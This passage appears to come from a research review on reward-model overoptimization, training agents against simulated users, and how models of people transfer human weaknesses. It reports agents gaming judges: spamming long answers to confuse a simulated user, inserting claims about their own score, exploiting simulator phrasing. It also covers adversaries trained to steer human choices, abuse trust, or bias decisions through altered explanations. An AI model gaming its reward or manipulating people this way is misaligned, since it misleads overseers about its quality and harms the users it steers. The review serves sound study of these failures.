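If a learned judge is the weak point, a designer might try to do without one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the agent on people's comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones, relative to the starting agent. DPO doesn't require training a reward model, and the agent produces no new outputs during training for a judge to overrate.

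Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same curve anyway. They trained agents of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. As a stand-in for true value, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the agent's summary to the one in the dataset. This share rose and then fell as the agents moved further from their starting point. Many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

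The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, has the same shape as their best-of-n formula and fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a curve in d that rises and then falls, but they don't show that it needs a logarithmic term.

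These methods still use a model of the human judge, but it is now part of the agent. A response's score is the logarithm of p(y)/q(y), the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. The comparisons don't determine this score for responses that nobody compared. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. An agent that splits its output evenly between those two fits the data perfectly, but so does an agent that almost always gives the third response, which was never compared. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that were absent from the comparisons.

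Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest agent overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline in quality. Weaker agents relied more on simple features such as length. But correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features an agent can exploit.

### Larger judges and more accurate judges

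Later work mostly confirms that larger judges are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the agent tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter judge, answer length stayed much more stable and the agent scored about 3% higher on a mathematics test. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that a 32-billion-parameter reward model beat a 9-billion-parameter one on mathematics, science and coding, but the smaller model was clearly better on AlignBench, a test of open-ended questions in Chinese. A larger model may fit the noise in people's preferences more closely.

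A developer would like to choose a judge by testing it on comparisons it has not seen. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that this works, since proxies with the same test loss seemed to withstand optimization equally well whatever their size. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this can fail. They trained language-model judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict which of two stories a 32-billion-parameter gold judge would prefer. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the judges supplied the reward for training story-writing agents, the agents trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak score from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings.

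Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a judge would train an agent, even between versions of one judge. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better agent than the same judge did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The accuracy test uses stories written by people, while the agent writes its own, which grow less like those in the test as training continues. This is a likely cause of the reversal, but the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, so the experiment can't isolate it.

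This study also complicates the reassuring result about larger agents. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter agent peaked at about step 320 of training, while an 8-billion-parameter agent peaked at about step 130 and then declined. With verdict-only judges, larger agents reached higher gold scores and showed no such early decline. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak's position in KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger agent could reach the same divergence in fewer steps. But in this experiment, the larger agent left less than half as many steps before training needed to stop.

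### How much search a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data changes a and b. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the best achievable gain does follow one, growing roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the designers allow.

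The rule comes from a simple model. The true values of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Before optimization, the agent chooses among suitable responses without knowing their values. The comparisons then reveal something about some of them. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the starting agent cannot exceed

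σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This bound combines a limit from the agent's budget with one from the data. An agent with a budget of K nats can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K responses. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ·√(2·log N) above the mean on average, so the budget limits the average gain to about σ·√(2K). This also explains why the curves of Gao and colleagues start out roughly in proportion to d. In the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The agent can choose well only among these, because it has learned nothing about the rest, so its gain cannot exceed that from picking the best of about 2pM responses, however large its budget.

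The smaller of K and log(pM) is the effective limit. If K is well below log(pM), the designers leave some of the information in the comparisons unused. Raising K well above log(pM) adds search that can only follow the proxy's errors, because no information is left to guide it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM).

The data limit rises slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. It is about 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. Doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion.

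The safety margin grows just as slowly. Ten times as many comparisons add log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the KL budget they can support. Gao and colleagues observed that without a penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the training therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, while doubling the data supports only 0.7 nats more. If a designer responds to overoptimization by collecting more comparisons of the same kind, the added data will soon fail to keep up with longer training. The proof assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing which responses are good, so it doesn't cover fresh comparisons of the outputs that the optimized agent now produces.

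The theorem also doesn't imply that true value must fall once the budget is too large. In the proof, the proxy gives each response its expected value given the comparisons, so a response gets the average if the data contain no information about it. An agent that optimizes this proxy stops improving when the information runs out, but it never gets worse. Actual reward models give confident scores to unfamiliar outputs, which causes the decline in true value. Ensembles and pessimistic scores are meant to make real reward models more like the cautious proxy in the proof.

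### How well the rule is tested

The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n with the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so growth is much slower than a power law would predict. The result also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

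However, log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a curve and its square root look alike over that range. For the larger proxies, the square root's advantage was clearer when the labels had no noise. The experiments tested how the peak depends on the amount of data, using best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimal agent under a KL penalty. They did not include an actual training run or human comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement, so a budget taken from this rule would probably stop it too early.

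Even where the rule holds, it describes how the budget should grow and not where it should start. The constant p, which reflects how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, is unknown for a real dataset. The designers still need some true scores to find the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows how to use them for best-of-n. Let r(u) be the average true value of outputs that beat a fraction u of the starting agent's outputs on the proxy's score. Since the winner has density n·u^(n−1), true value stops rising at the n for which

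∫ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. A single sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores is enough to estimate r(u) and solve for n. The calculation can also reveal that there is no useful peak. In tests with proxies of 44 million parameters, some proxies disagreed with the gold model so badly that the best choice was not to optimize at all.

### What a gold model leaves out

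These studies treat the gold model's verdict as the truth, so they leave out the consistent errors that human judges make. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. People who label outputs sometimes choose one that only appears to do what they want. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

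In their own riddle example, the gold model scored the sentence about potholes at 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. Because the experiment uses the gold score as its measure of true quality, the search that ended with the potholes sentence counts as a success.

Raychev and colleagues' gold judge learned from Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new story pairs. In one setting where the verdict-only judge did well, 94% of the agent's stories at its peak began with the same line. A reader of many such stories would soon tire of the repetition, but a judge that sees two at a time may not penalize it. A different, larger judge preferred the best outputs from verdict-only judges to those from reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the gold judge's ranking. A gold model and proxies from the same model family may also share errors, which the gap between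 their scores can't reveal.

Replacing the gold model with people, as *AlpacaFarm* does, makes H0 a real human verdict but doesn't solve this, because people have consistent biases of their own. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer responses, and choosing the best of 16 responses raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from this fixed bias. True value could start to fall well before the human verdict does, and none of these curves would show it.

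None of these experiments tested for deliberate deception, either. Gao and colleagues judged their agents too weak to figure out how to deceive the proxy, and warned that the laws may break down once agents can. The agents that Rafailov, Raychev, Aouad and their colleagues studied had at most 8 billion parameters. The smooth curves describe agents that find a judge's errors by trial and selection. An agent that understood its judge could go straight to a large error, without the gradual decline that a designer would use to decide when to stop.

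## Training agents against simulated users

A reward model scores a finished response, but an agent that changes flight bookings or helps with an essay has to ask questions, take corrections and act on what it learns during a conversation. It needs a partner to practice this with, and conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train such agents against simulated users.

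### The training loop

Each training episode starts with a task that the simulated user knows and the agent does not, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for a larger size, but only if the store has them in black. The simulated user makes a request. The agent answers or uses a tool, for example to search the store's database, and the simulated user reacts. This continues until the simulated user ends the conversation or it reaches a turn limit. The agent's reward is a score for the conversation.

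*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes simulated users as "text world models", which predict in words how an agent's surroundings will change after an action. A simulated user predicts a person's next reply, much as a simulated website predicts the next page after a click.

An agent's score can come from the simulated user, from a separate language-model judge, or from a rule that involves no model of a person. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service agents with a rule that compares the company's database with the state it should be in once the task is complete. If ten rows differ at the start and an action corrects two, the action earns a reward of 0.2. An action that breaks company policy earns a penalty. The agent cannot flatter or confuse this check, but it can still affect what the simulated user tells it.

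### Two roles and two kinds of error

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, distinguish a simulated user's two roles, conversing with the agent and evaluating it. Let V be the average true value of the agent's conversations with people, P the average score that the training judge would give those same conversations, and S the average score it gives the agent's conversations with the simulated user. Then

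V − S = (V − P) + (P − S)

The first bracket is the scoring error. The second is the situation error, the part of the score that depends on the agent talking to a simulation instead of a person. A perfect judge would reduce the scoring error to zero but leave the situation error unchanged, because it would correctly score conversations that no person would have had.

A simulated user also restores some of the agent's influence over its judge, which freezing the judge was meant to remove. The simulated user's weights stay fixed, but its replies depend on everything the agent has written in the conversation so far. If it also scores the conversation, the agent has many turns to influence that score, and some simulated users have rewarded agents for manipulating them. But this influence ends with the conversation, because the next one starts from the same frozen model.

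An agent that does well in training but badly with people may have learned an exploit, such as a phrasing that gets the simulated user to reveal the answer. Or it may have learned an honest skill that doesn't help with people, such as carrying out requests that are always complete and clearly worded. In that case the training failed to transfer, but the agent exploited nothing. Further training tends to strengthen an exploit, while further training in a skill that doesn't transfer mostly wastes effort.

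### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They had 451 people, and then 31 language models, play the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

Their index of how closely a simulator resembles people runs from 0 to 100. It averages six measures: communication style, how users give information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and ratings of the agent. The score for each feature of behavior is twice the smaller of the simulator's rate and people's rate, divided by the sum of the two rates and multiplied by 100. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Separate groups of people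 scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and they often politely tried something else after a mistake that real customers would complain about. Only 1% of turns were short when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 29% when a person did. This made the agent's job easier. The database check passed 63.6% of the agent's conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The agent and the check were the same in both cases, so the situation error was as large as 14 percentage points.

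*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on τ-bench, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when leading models play the user and 63.6% with people. The paper names GPT-5.5 as the agent, but 63.6% is exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from that earlier study, part of the wider gap reflects a better agent.

As judges, the models rated the experience of talking to the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%, but slightly underrated how often the agent completed the task.

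A database check avoids this bias but has its own problems. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Given the 63.6% pass rate, this means people and the check disagreed about almost half of the conversations. But the overall success rate was about 68% according to participants and 64% according to the check, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the disagreement. Faulty tasks probably caused some of it, since later audits found errors in this version of τ-bench.

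Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. Prompting did not easily fix the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human and others less so, and its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The study found errors that could lead to exploitation or failed transfer, but it involved no training and so did not show that either occurs.

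### An exploit in the replies

Zeng and colleagues looked for exploitation during training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user and the database check as the source of reward. The two runs differed only in the simulated user's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The simulated user words its replies in much the same way every time at a temperature of 0.1 and varies them more at 1.0.

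The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward, and sooner. In tests with the same simulated user, its results stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1 as the user, they rose and then fell. On retail tasks, they peaked around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, although the training reward did not indicate a problem. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less reward, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

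Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models, but the score in their study was wrong. Here the reward checked the database's actual state, so any exploit had to work through the replies. Zeng and colleagues suggest the agent learned phrasings that got extra hints or more favorable responses from DeepSeek-V3.2.

They infer this from the curves, which could also be explained without exploitation. An agent that spends hundreds of steps with one predictable partner may gradually lose its ability to deal with anyone who talks differently, so it would transfer worse as training continues. The higher reward at low temperature fits both explanations, because a consistent user is also easier to learn from. The result is therefore good evidence of over-specialization and weaker evidence of active exploitation.

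In either case, testing an agent with the simulator that trained it can hide the damage. The best agent in *LOGIGEN* completed 79.5% of tasks on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, but DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user in both training and testing. The training used the safer temperature of 1.0, which makes a hidden decline less likely but does not rule it out.

### Exploits that reach the score

The evidence of exploitation is more direct when one model both plays the user and gives the reward. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) describes agents trained on puzzles about a hidden story, with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in both roles. Agents learned to submit long answers over and over, which confused Qwen3-8B into revealing hidden information or rewarding answers that did not meet its criteria. The agents thus exploited its mistakes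 both in replying as the user and in scoring answers.

When GPT-4o took over both roles for the test, agents trained with a standard method kept only 15% of their training reward. The paper's method first shows agents examples of better behavior, then penalizes them for submitting answers repeatedly without gathering information in between. Agents trained this way earned less reward in training but kept 58% of it and scored about twice as high in the test (0.11 compared with 0.06). GPT-4o may be a stricter judge, so the lost reward does not measure the exploit exactly. But the behavior makes this the clearest case of active exploitation among these studies.

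The simulated user can also be the model being trained. *OdysSim* (2026) trained language models to imitate people and used other language models to judge many of the results. In one social task, the trained models learned to insert claims about their own score into the dialogue, such as that the relationship deserved a perfect rating. A detector found such claims in 20% to 25% of cases, and penalizing the ones it caught reduced that rate to nearly zero. However, the same detector was used to apply the penalty and measure the improvement, so the models may also have learned to make claims that it misses.

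Some judges in the same project subtracted points for each mistake. This led the models to give short replies such as "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. Scoring replies against a list of criteria and rewarding the models for matching the length and wording of real replies ended this behavior.

### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) evaluated simulated users by the assistants they produce. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm, scoring criteria and two language-model judges, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' messages in about 270,000 real conversations with chatbots.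 The judges had access to the user's goal, which the assistant had to find out.

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two assistants side by side. Each person chose the better reply over at least five turns. The assistant trained against the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training brought no detectable benefit. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained against the role-playing model. Both differences were statistically significant.

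The training scores had looked far better. Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with, and the judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100. In one version of role-play, the model received a random persona, such as an impatient user.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
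|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Simulator fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model gained 20 points with that model but only 12 with the fine-tuned simulators. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with every partner in the table. Testing with the role-playing model alone would have shown almost no difference between the two assistants. In a related comparison, an assistant trained with a role-playing model that opened with real users' requests fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator grew longer.

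People in the study did not notice even the 12-point gain. The comparison is imperfect, because a score and a win rate are different measures and the study covered only writing tasks. But the table relies on the same kind of judging as the training reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judges score highly. On WildBench, a test built from 1,024 real conversations and scored by three other judges, the assistant trained with role-play beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Testing across simulators therefore identified the better assistant but probably exaggerated how much training with role-play had helped.

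Using a larger role-playing model as the simulated user did not help. With personas, the assistant trained against the original 14-billion-parameter simulator had a 61.3% win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench. Newer simulators with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 60.0% and 63.3%, which are not significant changes. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose with size, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the real messages.

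These results mostly show that gains from training failed to transfer to people. The assistant trained with role-play did about as well with people as it had before training, and showed no sign of the decline that an exploit can cause. On WildBench, it trailed the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator most in creative writing, where success depends on the user's wishes, and did not trail significantly in mathematics or coding. Training with simulated users who are too easy would explain this pattern without any exploit.

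Suh and colleagues warn that as an assistant changes during training, it may steer the fine-tuned simulator into conversations unlike any in the simulator's data and then exploit the unrealistic replies. One remedy is to retrain the simulator as the assistant changes. Another is to start each episode partway through a real conversation and simulate only a few more turns. With so few simulated turns, though, the assistant may not learn to ask questions that help only later in the conversation.

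Phan and colleagues went further in making the simulated user realistic. Their simulator learned from real conversations and from users' own reports of what they were thinking. They also trained it to show 13 difficult habits, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify a request. They then froze the simulator and trained agents against it. With nine other simulators as users, these agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained against GPT-5.5, and they did better with all nine. The gains therefore carried over to other simulators, but it is less certain that they extend to people, given how much such tests overstated the performance of the assistant trained with role-play.

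In an extra step, another model turned the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes, which training used to decide which of the agent's words to reinforce. This raised the average to 31.1. It also gives the simulator a larger part in scoring, because its guesses about what a person would think now help shape the agent.

### Reacting to a changed agent

Training changes how the agent behaves, so a simulated user has to react sensibly to behavior that the people in its data never saw. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this with 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. In each session, the programmer had objected to something the agent did, such as committing a change too early. Kim and colleagues replayed every session with two new agents, telling one to repeat the actions that had drawn objections and the other to avoid them. A realistic simulated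 user should correct the second agent less.

The score for a replay is the share of the programmer's goals that the agent met, multiplied by (r + 1)/(s + 1), where r is the number of follow-up messages the real programmer sent and s is the number the simulated one sent. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after three follow-up messages, when the real programmer sent five, scores 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2.

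With three other simulator designs, the careful agent won between 50.6% and 55.6% of comparisons, which is not significantly better than chance. With Kim and colleagues' own simulator, it won 66.3%, coming out ahead in 52 sessions and behind in 23. After every turn, this simulator checks the new agent's actions against a list of what the programmer wanted, what counted as acceptable work and what prompted each request.

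One of the other designs follows a script of the programmer's original messages, with a condition for sending each one. When the new agent left the recorded path, no message fitted, so the simulated user usually accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. In 96.1% of its replays, this simulator stayed passive at least once where the real programmer had stepped in. Yet when Kim and colleagues compared single replies on the original recordings, the scripted simulator scored 51.3 out of 100 for similarity to the real programmer and their own scored 53.2. Testing only on recorded conversations would have shown little difference between them.

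Kim and colleagues' simulator also has a blind spot, since it does not react to anything the recording gives no evidence about. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the programmer never expressed a view on comments in the recording, the simulated programmer ignores them. The study did not train agents against the simulator, so it does not show an exploit or a failure to transfer. But an agent trained against it could pick up any bad habit that the recorded agent lacked, and the simulated programmer would not object.

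## How accurate human models inherit human weaknesses

A more accurate simulated programmer would object to the unwanted comments, as the real programmer would, but it would also accept any bad code that the real programmer wrongly accepts. Greater accuracy therefore leaves the agent fewer of the model's own errors to exploit, but even a perfect model would approve whatever would mislead the person.

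In the earlier notation, better prediction shrinks the model's error, H0 − M, and leaves the person's fixed error, V − H0, unchanged for any given output. But it changes which output the agent selects. Suppose true value, the person's error and the model's error are independent and normally distributed, and the first two have a variance of 1. The agent keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs. The table splits the selected output's average score into true value, the person's error and the model's error.

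| Variance of the model's error | Winner's score | True value | Person's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 5.61 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |

The designers do best with the perfect model, since the winner's true value rises from 1.45 to 2.29. But the winner also misleads the person more, because the search no longer selects partly for the model's noise. Showing the winner to a person also becomes a weaker check. The person's verdict would remove 60% of the score with the least accurate model, but would confirm the whole score with the perfect one, even though half of that score is a mistake.

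### Steering people with a model of them

This argument assumes that an exploit found by searching a model can work on real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this directly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In their main experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares, and a smiling or sad face shows whether the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decides which squares would give a reward. It tries to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it cannot simply reward only the target.

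Dezfouli and colleagues used the choices of 484 people who had played without this adversary to train a small recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. The network updates an internal state after every choice and reward. They then froze its weights and, without human participants, trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary could read the network's internal state and earned a reward whenever the network chose the target.

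Finally, 157 new people played against the trained adversary. The network no longer made choices, but used each person's choices to update its internal state, which the adversary used to place the next rewards. The adversary had steered the network to the target on 76.4% of trials, and it steered people there on 70%. Relative to an even split of 50%, about three-quarters of the effect carried over to people.

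The adversary had learned about human choice only from the network, so it could succeed with new people only by using regularities that the network had copied from the original players. Its tactics in simulations included rewarding the target when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice them. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded choice of the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just as they left it.

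The adversary did worse with people than with the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. The adversary may also have learned some tricks that worked only on the network. The researchers warn that an adversary can push a model into situations missing from its data, where its predictions are poor. They kept their networks small to limit this problem.

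How well an exploit transfers depends on how closely the model matches the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, and it steered Q-learning to the target on about 73% of trials. The same adversary succeeded on only 58.1% of trials against the network fitted to people, and the adversary built for people succeeded on 55.2% against Q-learning. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) reports a similar result in simulations of the same task. A reward schedule optimized for the right model of the player produced a 64% bias, while one optimized for the wrong model produced 53%, less than the 55% from a schedule based on general psychological principles.

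The adversary can sometimes work without watching the person. In another experiment, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary fixed the order of the symbols in advance, using a network fitted to data from 770 people. It placed more rare symbols late in the task, when people make more mistakes. The new participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

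These adversaries were rewarded for steering people, and the tasks were simple games for small sums. Choosing between two squares is also different from judging quality. The experiments therefore show that exploits can carry over from a frozen model to people, but not how often an agent trained for approval would find one.

### A rough model is enough

A human model can pass on human weaknesses without being very accurate. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who make decisions with AI advice. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The AI system gave a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact about the case had contributed.

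For each of four tasks, Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people and trained a small neural network to predict them. The networks were 65% to 79% accurate. Li and Yin then searched for explanations that would lead the network to a chosen decision, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They did not change the recommendations, and they required each altered explanation to still support its recommendation.

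New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two fairness measures. In the fourth, the difference was only marginally significant. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Nobody had asked them to look for manipulation, so these ratings do not show that a warned person would miss it.

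The two sides of the dilemma can therefore occur together, because a model can make its own errors and still share human weaknesses. A network that wrongly predicts a third of people's decisions has many errors of its own, yet a search against it can still find explanations that sway people. Improving a poor human model therefore does not mean losing a period when its differences from people kept it safe.

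### Images that fool networks and people

Image research shows more clearly how a model's accuracy affects which of its errors people share. An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes with these images than with photographs that had the same alteration applied upside down. When neither of the two available answers was correct, their choices matched the alteration's target more often than chance would predict.

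The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same number of participants and the same kinds of images, and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. In Elsayed and colleagues' tests, the altered images fooled networks not used to design them 57% to 89% of the time.

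Veerabadran and colleagues then gave people unlimited time. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Across three experiments, their choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, with the smallest alterations, people's choices matched on 52% of trials, while those of a network that had not helped design the images matched on 85.3%. Even with the largest alterations, people made few mistakes when naming what a single image showed.

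Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found even less agreement when they tightened the controls. They studied a different kind of adversarial image, an abstract pattern that a network confidently labels as an object. An earlier study had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network, but it counted a participant as agreeing after two matches in 48 trials. Blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% by that standard. On average, its participants matched the network on only 10% of images, where chance was 2%.

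Dujmović and colleagues also varied the answer choices. When people chose between the network's label and three random labels, they picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also fitted the image's colors or shapes, this fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For some other kinds of image, agreement was no better than chance. It was also no better for images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, so many models can share an error that people don't make.

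Most of these networks were poor models of human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared ordinary networks with "robustified" ones in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). Robustified networks are trained on altered images until small alterations affect them less, and they respond to images more like people do. The researchers used each kind of network to design alterations of the same limited size, then had people sort the images into nine categories.

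Alterations designed with an ordinary network barely affected people. When a robustified network was used instead, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the alteration aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. So the network that was harder to fool and closer to human vision was much more useful for changing what people saw.

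These people may not have been wrong. Gaziv and colleagues count the original category as the correct answer, but an alteration that makes most people see a cat may have turned the picture into one of a cat. The alterations were smaller than the usual difference between two natural photographs, which makes the result surprising but does not settle what the altered picture shows. The evidence for the dilemma is that the two kinds of network had very different effects on people under the same limit on alterations.

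### Shared taste in formatting

Reward models and language-model judges learn human preferences along with any biases those preferences contain. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared responses that human and GPT-4 judges preferred with those they rejected. The human verdicts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, and the GPT-4 verdicts came from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

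| Feature | Preferred by people | Rejected by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |

People and GPT-4 favored the same features, and GPT-4 usually favored them more strongly. But better answers may contain more lists, and the two sets of responses came from different sources. Zhang and colleagues therefore took 200 responses with each feature and removed only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time, unless the formatting made the answer easier to read. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on models, so the evidence for a bias in people is weaker.

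If people overrate lists, an accurate model of their judgment would have the same bias, and any further preference for lists would be model error. Training can exploit both. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset from which they had removed every comparison containing a list, and it chose lists 51% of the time. Adding comparisons that favored lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Agents trained against reward models with such biases then used more of the favored formatting. Changing its formatting is usually easier for an agent than improving its answer.

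### Simulated people who change their minds

To stay realistic over a long conversation, a simulated user must change its mind as a person would. Its final verdict then predicts H1, the influenced person's verdict, so the simulation reproduces the influence shift.

This happened in another of Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can pass some to a trustee. The amount passed on triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. The researchers fitted a network to people's investments, froze it and trained a trustee against it to earn as much as possible. The trustee learned to return a lot in early rounds, which built up the investor's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It also earned significantly more from 209 new people than a trustee that chose its repayments at random.

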